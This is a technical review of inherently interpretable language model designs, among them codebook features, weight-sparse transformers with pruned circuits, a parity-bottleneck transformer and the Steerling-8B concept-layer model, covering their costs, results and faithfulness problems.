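The weights on the sense vectors come from a full 124-million-parameter transformer inside the model, which is no easier to read than usual. A reader can see that the model used the "fiction" sense of "science" but not why it chose that sense. Self-explaining networks have the same weakness. They also share a loophole that Hewitt and colleagues point out in Backpacks: with enough independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex weighting network could treat them as arbitrary building blocks. On whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable, they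 answer "No, but we believe no architecture is." They claim only that the effect of an edit is predictable, and they leave open whether the design would work at larger sizes.

### Discrete codes and programs

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the continuous output of a feed-forward layer or attention head with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. Only that combination passes to the rest of the model. A person can look up the texts on which a given code is active, or switch a code on to change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues classify this as a concept bottleneck whose concepts nobody has named in advance.

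A description made of discrete codes can still be long. Choosing 8 codes from 10,000 allows about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations, and each later layer receives a running total to which many earlier layers and heads have added their codes. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters. Wide codebooks also need a lot of memory and computation, because the computer has to store every code and compare each activation with all of them.

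Dan Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs (2023) are discrete throughout. Each attention head reads named variables with a fixed set of values, picks one token by a learned rule and writes the result to a new variable. To reverse a four-letter string, a head needs only the rule that position 1 reads from position 4, position 2 from position 3, and so on. After training, software converts the network into a Python program that computes exactly the same function, whereas a formula fitted to a spline only approximates it. Friedman and colleagues demonstrated this on small tasks such as sorting short lists, checking brackets and finding names in sentences. They did not build a general text generator, and even small programs can contain long lookup tables whose purpose a reader must work out.

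### The ParityTransformer

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) wanted each feed-forward layer to receive a few active features from a codebook of tens of thousands. Learning and storing a direction for every feature would have increased their model from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters and made training take about three times as long per token. They instead compute each feature's direction from its number whenever the model needs it, so the directions don't have to be stored.

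The calculation uses parity, which is whether a count is even or odd. A toy version represents eight features, numbered 0 to 7 in binary, in a hidden state with four coordinates. The first coordinate is always +½. Each of the other three is +½ if selected digits of the feature's binary number contain an even number of ones, and −½ if they contain an odd number.

| Feature | Binary | Coordinate 2 (digit 1) | Coordinate 3 (digits 1 and 2) | Coordinate 4 (digits 2 and 3) |
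|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | +½ | −½ | +½ |
| 5 | 101 | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| 6 | 110 | −½ | +½ | −½ |

The dot product of features 3 and 5 is 0, and that of features 5 and 6 is ½. No two of the eight features overlap by more than ½, positively or negatively. In the real model, the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, and a table of 2,048 rows with 22 binary digits each defines all the feature directions. Mack and colleagues choose the digits with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes and prove that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.04.

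The directions are arbitrary, and training has to give them meanings. Mack and colleagues assume that any list of nearly perpendicular directions will come to represent readable features if only a few can be active at once. For each token, the model first picks the 16 strongest entries of the hidden state. Each entry has a fixed set of "children" among the computed directions. The model scores only these children and keeps the best 32. The feed-forward layer receives only the sum of these 48 features.

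Mack and colleagues trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters, roughly the size range of the GPT-2 models, on 20 billion tokens. They then measured how much training an ordinary model of the same shape needed to reach about the same loss.

| Model | Extra tokens | Extra time per token | Total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 million parameters | 9.4× | 1.5× | about 14× |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7× | 1.2× | about 8× |

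They call this a modest tax and contrast it with transformers that have almost all their weights set to zero, which they say cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as ordinary models. A factor of eight would still be prohibitive for a company whose training runs cost many millions of dollars. The factor is smaller for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In return, the features gave better control than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the ordinary models. Mack and colleagues edited up to four features at a time to make the model change its answer, for instance from "he" to "she". The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks, although one task had only about 20 usable pairs of prompts. Its features also showed almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases where it applies because a more specific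 one activates instead. When the researchers pushed the models towards chosen topics, both effects were weak. On a scale that runs to 2, the ParityTransformer's best average topic score was about 0.23, against 0.18 for the autoencoder.

The features were harder to describe in words than those of autoencoders. They scored 0.80 on a test of how well a language model can explain when a feature is active, while two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. The test has a known flaw, since autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights score almost as well as those fitted to trained transformers. Still, the result suggests that a person may find these features no easier to understand even though they certainly affect the computation, a distinction that the word "readable" tends to hide.

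The guarantee also covers only the feed-forward layers. Mack and colleagues tried placing the same bottleneck before attention and reached a similar loss, but the features were less readable, so they let attention keep reading the full hidden state. Information can therefore move between tokens and to the output without passing through the 48 features.

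## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Training a weight-sparse transformer forces almost every weight to zero, so the model has few connections of any kind. The ParityTransformer, by contrast, limits what its feed-forward layers receive but does not restrict attention. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They reasoned that if each neuron can read and write only a few entries of the hidden state, spreading one concept over many neurons becomes harder, which discourages superposition.

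### Training and pruning

The models follow the design of GPT-2, most with eight layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix, regardless of sign, and sets the others to zero. If four weights are 0.80, −0.02, 0.31 and −0.45 and half are kept, they become 0.80, 0, 0 and −0.45. The next step still computes an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The share of weights allowed to be nonzero starts at 100% and shrinks, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A table that adjusts the next token's logits using only the current token stays dense, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

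Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they froze the model's weights and learned an on/off switch for every node. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still solve the task, with every other node fixed at its average value over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

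### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string of text can begin with a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark must match. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in three steps.

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read the opening mark. One, the detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
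2. A later attention head looks back from the end of the string. It gives each earlier token a weight that grows with the product of a "query" number from the current token and a "key" number from the earlier one. The query here is constant and the key comes from the detector, so nearly all the attention goes to the opening mark.
3. The head passes on the weighted sum of the tokens' "value" numbers, which come from the classifier. A positive sum raises the logit for a closing double mark, and a negative sum raises the logit for a single one.

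Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 0.94. If the classifier gives +2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the head passes on about +1.9 or −1.9.

The circuit solves the task almost perfectly when activations in the rest of the network are held at their averages, and deleting the circuit from the full network ruins performance. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of its nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data.

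### A failure that the circuit predicted

Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The model detects each opening bracket. One attention head averages these detections over the text by attending equally to all tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The table shows what this mechanism would do with a cut-off of 0.15.

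| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the full, unpruned model. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, but this is weaker evidence that they count brackets the same way, since other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

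This circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They only partly explain how the model does a third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place that defines it, then later uses the name to look up the type. The researchers chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each analysis took one researcher about a day.

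### Size and cost

Over the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Part of that gap may come from how Gao and colleagues measure size. They prune nodes but count edges, so a dense model's count includes all the weights between the remaining nodes, including any too small to matter.

Making a model of fixed size sparser simplified its circuits but raised its loss. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant simplified the circuits and lowered the loss. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine learning conference,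 still lists this as a challenge.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form blocks. A program must therefore either multiply mostly zeros or use slower units on the chip. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training also has to compute updates for the zeroed weights to decide which should become nonzero again.

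Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a purpose-built chip could not close it, because the wiring needed to route individual weights would take up space. They conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this "a terrible cost" and says he accepts the drawback of having to train a new model for the sake of clean circuits.

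More efficient computation would not solve every problem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. Leo Gao and his co-authors expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and accept that capable models may do some things in ways that cannot be described simply. Commenting on Gao's forum announcement of the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that circuits for a model's goals would presumably involve far more than two neurons.

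### Cheaper routes to small circuits

Researchers can avoid the compute needed to train a large sparse model by using a small one to study an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's and back before every attention and feed-forward layer. They also do hybrid runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers. The loss penalises inaccurate translations and differences between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's.

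In one test, the researchers gave a four-layer sparse model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the number that records the quote type to indicate a single one. When they used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They did the same with a number that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker. These tests suggest that the dense model stores similar information in a place the bridge can locate, but not that it computes the information the same way. A bridged model is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so its faithfulness needs separate evidence. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception, instead of on everything a large model does.

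Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoided the second model by approximating each weight matrix of a dense model as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. The numbers passed between the two matrices serve as nodes, each of which depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small and then retrained the nonzero values.

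| | Decomposed GPT-2 Small | Sparse model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in those matrices | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Training text | 20.6 million tokens | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Loss on new text | 3.44 | 3.45 |

Deleting the decomposed model's circuits harmed its performance on all four test tasks. On two of them, deleting the sparse model's circuits made almost no difference or improved performance. But only about 68 per cent of the weights in this comparison were zero, against 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison does not show that decomposition could replace training at that level of sparsity. The decomposed model's loss was 3.90 before retraining, so the approximation alone had changed its behaviour considerably.

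A third option is to restrict activations and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can affect the output for any token. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for random guessing.

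The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95 per cent of that probability, and deleting them left 20 per cent of it. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, though for one prompt 50 neurons were not enough to reach the 95 per cent target. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. That is a far smaller increase than sparse weights require, but the connections between neurons remain dense. The model is also tiny, and they say it is incapable of abstract reasoning and lacks world knowledge. They offer it mainly for testing other interpretability methods against neurons whose roles are already fairly clear.

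### Circuits that pruning can invent

If a network can still solve a task with most of its nodes fixed at their average values, that does not prove the full network solves it the same way. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test gives supposedly irrelevant nodes their values from other inputs instead of their averages, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing.

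Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. On one of his three tasks, however, the size advantage was small, and one sparse model had none. He also found several ways the pruned circuits misrepresented the models.

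He first made up a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about 10. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but a method that finds circuits for behaviour the model never learned can also find false explanations of real behaviour.

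Some nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the original model. An attention head that focused on the person's name in the original model attended to every word equally in the pruned circuit. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names. This was not true of the full model, so the circuit left out an important part of what the model does.

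Drori's most telling test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's.

| First name | Second name | Right pronoun | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
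|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex (a man) | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex (a man) | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The original model was right 89 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they were the same, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders were the same, so they used the wrong rule, and anyone who read one of them would have drawn a false conclusion about the model.

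One possible cause is layer normalisation. Pruning shrinks the hidden state, so the normalisation scales up whatever remains, and a few weak nodes can determine the answer. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits larger. It helped them follow the right rule in one model but hindered them in a smaller one.

Drori states that these results show a problem with the pruning method and reveal little about sparse training itself. He set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, though he later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. This surprised a commenter who had run similar experiments and generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The choice between zero and averages matters when applying Drori's results to OpenAI's circuits, which used averages.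 The bracket circuit also correctly predicted how the full model would behave on new kinds of input, a test that Drori's bad circuits failed. Korznikov and colleagues, however, set deleted neurons to zero and chose each circuit to fit a single prompt, so their circuits need the same scrutiny.

Another commenter explained how pruning can mislead. Suppose three nodes add 2, 3 and −3 to a logit, for a total of 2. Deleting the last two leaves the total unchanged, so the first node looks like the whole circuit. But deleting only the second would give −1, and deleting only the third would give 5. The commenter proposed letting an adversary delete whichever combination of the discarded nodes does the most damage, leaving the rest on. A faithful circuit should survive any such choice, within limits that stop the adversary from exploiting random noise.

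*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weights into simple components and trains them to preserve the model's behaviour under adversarial deletions. The Goodfire researchers found these adversarial deletions important for identifying which components really affect an output, and they think this casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

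A third commenter objected to Drori's use of earlier studies in which pruning found useful circuits even in random networks. The commenter wrote that a search through enough oddly shaped scraps of metal will turn up a usable screw, but that this doesn't make it pointless to study real screws. The commenter had mistaken those studies for a known result about parts of random networks that learn well when trained, and accepted the correction that these circuits had not been trained at all.

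### Describing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines when each weight in a sparse model matters across ordinary text, without pruning the model to a task. The paper's software switches off one weight in a feed-forward layer and records where the predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

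To test a rule, the software switches the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. If the rule is right, the loss should be close to normal. Keeping the weight on only where the rule does not apply should leave the loss almost as high as switching it off everywhere. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0000 and switching the weight off everywhere raises it to 2.0010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, that recovers 90 per cent of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.0009, that recovers 10 per cent. A rule passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75 per cent, restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

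A rule might pass by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one on ten more samples of text and counted only those that passed reliably.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

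Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because both learned from the same stories. The share of weights that could be described was more than six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. This supports his view that sparse training may be sound even if the pruning is not. The four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict version of the test.

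The rules can also show detail that a neuron's overall label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations if the zeros count as explained, which is true but not very informative because the zeros do nothing. In the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may still have a clear role, since the rules cover only nearby tokens and cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Readers can also learn from a successful rule only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

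## Language models with a concept layer before the output

The designers of a concept layer choose the concepts first and train the model to use them, whereas sparse training leaves researchers to work out afterwards what each part of a model does. Chung-En Sun and colleagues brought concept bottlenecks to large language models in 2024. Their text classifier scores a list of concepts that ChatGPT proposed and passes the scores to a linear layer. Their text generator also has unnamed neurons for information that no short list of concepts covers, and an extra loss discourages those neurons from duplicating the concepts. A user can change the generated text by raising or lowering a concept's score. But the concepts came from datasets of reviews and news, and Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a model trained on web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers.

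The language model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. Guide Labs announced it in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026) as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts and to training data.

### Labelling the training text

No existing list of concepts covered such varied text, so Madsen and colleagues built one automatically. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. Software grouped similar tags into concepts, removed duplicates and gave each concept a name and a description. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text. Many of the concepts are topics, while others describe tone. In a pilot study, human raters generally accepted the names.

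A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. The model therefore computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept at each token. During training, each concept's activations are combined into the probability that at least one token expresses it, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − activation) over the tokens. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the passage has the label, the loss falls as this probability rises.

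Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that a mask marker has replaced. It writes in blocks of 64 masked positions, and at each step it fills the position where it is most confident.

### Three parts of a hidden state

Steerling's backbone is a transformer with 32 layers that computes a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers for each token. The concept module, which holds about 4 per cent of the model's parameters, then writes *h* as a sum of three parts:

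- *k̂* comes from the labelled concepts. Each concept has a learned vector, which the module multiplies by the concept's activation before adding up the results.
- *û* comes in the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model finds for itself during training.
- *ε* is the residual, defined as *h* − *k̂* − *û*.

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, a stage called mid-training, in which they limited each token to its 32 strongest labelled concepts and 128 strongest unlabelled ones.

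A token's logit is the dot product of this sum and the token's output vector, so the logit splits into the same parts. The table shows a made-up example for the token "gene".

| Part | Activation | Dot product with the vector for "gene" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled concept: genetic engineering | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Labelled concept: clinical tone | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
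| Residual *ε* | | | 1.0 |
| Logit | | | 8.0 |

The split is exact by definition, as in PRISM, the prototype language model, because the residual *ε* is defined as *h* − *k̂* − *û*. As long as the model keeps *ε*, its output layer receives the same vector as it would without the concept module, as Madsen and colleagues state. If random vectors replaced *k̂* and *û* and contributed −20 and 11 to the logit, *ε* would contribute 17 and the total would still be 8.

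An earlier post, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described the module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The sum alone does not ensure this, because *ε* can carry any information and the unlabelled concepts have no human description when training ends.

### Editing a concept in the released model

The documentation for Guide Labs' *Steerling* software package includes *ε* in the sum that goes to the output layer and describes it as a "small correction term". When *ε* is switched on, the software recalculates it each time the model runs, which has odd effects when someone edits a concept.

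If a user raises the unlabelled concept's contribution to "gene" from 2.4 to 5.4, the recalculated residual falls from 1.0 to −2.0 and the logit stays at 8. Editing only unlabelled concepts in this way therefore never changes the output.

When a user edits a labelled concept, the software leaves out the residual, *ε*. According to the explanation, switching off "genetic engineering" should lower the logit by 3.6, to 4.4. The software returns 3.4 because it also removes the residual's contribution of 1.0. Holding *ε* at its original value would give the predicted 4.4. Guide Labs' agreement condition therefore holds for this kind of edit only when the residual contributes very little.

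### Keeping the residual small

Training has to make the split meaningful, and Madsen and colleagues combine four losses for this purpose:

1. The language loss measures the error in predicting masked tokens.
2. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts for each passage with its labels.
3. The reconstruction loss subtracts the vectors of the correct labelled concepts from *h* and measures the squared distance between *û* and what remains.
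4. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between *k̂* and *û*, so that the two parts carry different information.

Training also uses dropout to randomly remove some of *ε*, so that the model cannot rely on it. The dropout rate was 10 per cent in the main run and 30 per cent in mid-training. To limit leakage, training starts by always replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct ones. It does this less and less often, and by the end of mid-training the model uses only its own predictions, as it must when nobody supplies labels.

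The reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unlabelled part, *û*, so they do not train the backbone to organise its hidden state, *h*, around the labels. If *û* learned to copy everything in *h* that the labelled concepts left out, the residual *ε* would be zero, but the model would be no easier to interpret.

The main measure of coverage, concept contribution, adds the sizes of the labelled and unlabelled contributions, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total size of all three parts. In the "gene" example it is (4.6 + 2.4)/8, or 87.5 per cent, and it would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed 0.1 and the unlabelled ones 6.9. Steerling's average after mid-training was 87.6 per cent, but the published figure does not separate labelled from unlabelled concepts. The code repository for Guide Labs' *Steerling* includes a notebook that separates them for individual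 tokens, so anyone with the model could measure the labelled share.

A meaningless split would also score well above zero. The random vectors that contributed −20 and 11 would have a concept contribution of 31/48, or 65 per cent, although they are unrelated to how the model works. In general, large random contributions score at least about 50 per cent, because the residual only has to be large enough to cancel them. Steerling's score rose from 62 to 85 per cent during the main run.

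Removing the residual, *ε*, is a better test. Guide Labs reported that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, which suggests that *k̂* and *û* together contain most of what the model needs for those tasks. Training without *ε* from the start did much more harm. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the one without a residual levelled off at about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, against 36 per cent for the one with it. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short texts, and guessing gives 25 per cent. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because of this result.

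Another of their comparisons shows that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its concepts are named correctly. They asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the output tokens that the concept's vector most strongly promotes. The score stalled near 2.6 for a model that stopped receiving correct concepts early in training, compared with about 3.7 for one that kept receiving them half the time. The two models predicted text equally well.

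### The scaling study

To test whether the penalty for adding a concept layer grows with model size, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the layer, using backbones of about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They conclude that the penalty is small and fixed, and that interpretability improves with scale.

Their fitted curves suggest that models with the concept layer improve faster as compute increases. Using ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 13 per cent for ordinary left-to-right models and 15 per cent for those with the layer. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11 and 15 per cent. Madsen's team attributes the difference to the fixed size of the concept list. The concept module makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model's parameters, which puts that model at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with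 scale look steeper. This also makes it hard to tell whether the layer's underlying performance penalty stays constant.

The curves predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 against an actual 2.72. If the loss were exact, this gap of 0.11 would mean that Steerling gave the right token about 10 per cent less probability than expected. A simpler straight-line extrapolation missed by 0.47. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the small models with concepts differ by a factor of only about 30, and Steerling used about 250 times the largest of them. The prediction is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but it depends on a single large model.

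They fitted the interpretability measures in two ways, one using compute alone and the other using the number of parameters and training tokens as separate variables. The table compares both sets of predictions with Steerling's results after mid-training.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
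| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment of vectors with names, 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The fits based on compute explain only 49 to 75 per cent of the variation among the small models. Those based on parameters and tokens explain 62 to 94 per cent, but they predict Steerling's independence loss less accurately. Steerling separated its labelled and unlabelled concepts better than one fit predicted and much worse than the other predicted.

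A low concept loss is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every label is absent from any given passage. If ten of the 33,732 concepts apply to a typical passage, a model that gives every concept the same probability of 10 in 33,732 will have a loss of only about 0.003. In its release announcement, Guide Labs reported a more useful measure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting labelled concepts in new text.

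Rewarding a model for producing the right explanation may make the explanation look right without making it describe the computation any better. The concept and independence losses are both training targets, and the reconstruction loss rewards a high concept contribution. Better scores on these measures show that training achieved its targets, but not that the targets capture what a reader wants to know. This problem affects the alignment score less, because the main training run did not reward it directly.

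### Accuracy and entanglement

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six partly different tests for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
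| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores roughly 10 per cent below the average of its peers, as Madsen's team reports, but the instruction-tuned version scores about 26 per cent below. The peers all date from 2023 to early 2025. Because they also differ in training data and compute, the table doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. To measure that, Guide Labs would need to compare Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text.

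Some of Steerling's weakness came from its training data and masking schedule rather than its concepts. The main run included little mathematics and code, and its masking schedule eventually hid about 80 per cent of the tokens. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training used more varied masking and a better mix of text, which raised the score from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent.

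The masking schedule also seems to have affected the concepts. The independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the main run and then rose sharply, meaning the labelled and unlabelled parts increasingly carried the same information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to heavy masking together with greater reliance on the model's own concept predictions. They had not seen the problem in their smaller experiments. A revised penalty reduced the overlap during mid-training, but the overlap grew again when they trained the model to follow instructions.

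| After this stage | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 1.91 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 1.55 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| Instruction training | 2.86 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

Madsen's team suggests that the overlap may arise because concepts appear differently in conversations than in ordinary text. If a user removes a concept, some of the same information may remain among the unlabelled concepts. Image classifiers with side channels have the same problem. Concept contribution cannot detect it, and in this case rose while the overlap grew.

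### Traces to the prompt and the training data

To measure how much each prompt token matters, Steerling's software gradually changes the token's input vector from that of the mask marker to its actual value and averages how strongly the logit responds along the way. Because training includes many masked tokens, the mask is a better stand-in for missing information than a row of zeros. But training uses only masks and real tokens, never the blends along this path, contrary to what Madsen and colleagues say. The validity condition therefore holds for replacing a whole token with a mask, but not for the intermediate steps.

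The trace from output to training data is weaker still. A small network translates between the internal spaces of two models, and the software then looks up training passages whose vectors resemble that of the output. Guide Labs had spoken of training data that "drove the output", but the later technical report makes clear that the method measures similarity, not causal influence.

### Steering with concept vectors

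Steering changes what a model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. To steer Steerling towards a concept, the software adds a multiple of the concept's vector to the hidden state at masked positions, starting at a chosen layer. Steerling already has a vector for each concept, whereas researchers who steer ordinary models in a similar way have to estimate one after training.

Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on how well it was written. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

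| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed concepts more strongly than prompting did but made the writing worse. About a third of concepts, less common ones, never activated at any steering strength. Training had not included added concept vectors, so these interventions failed the validity condition.

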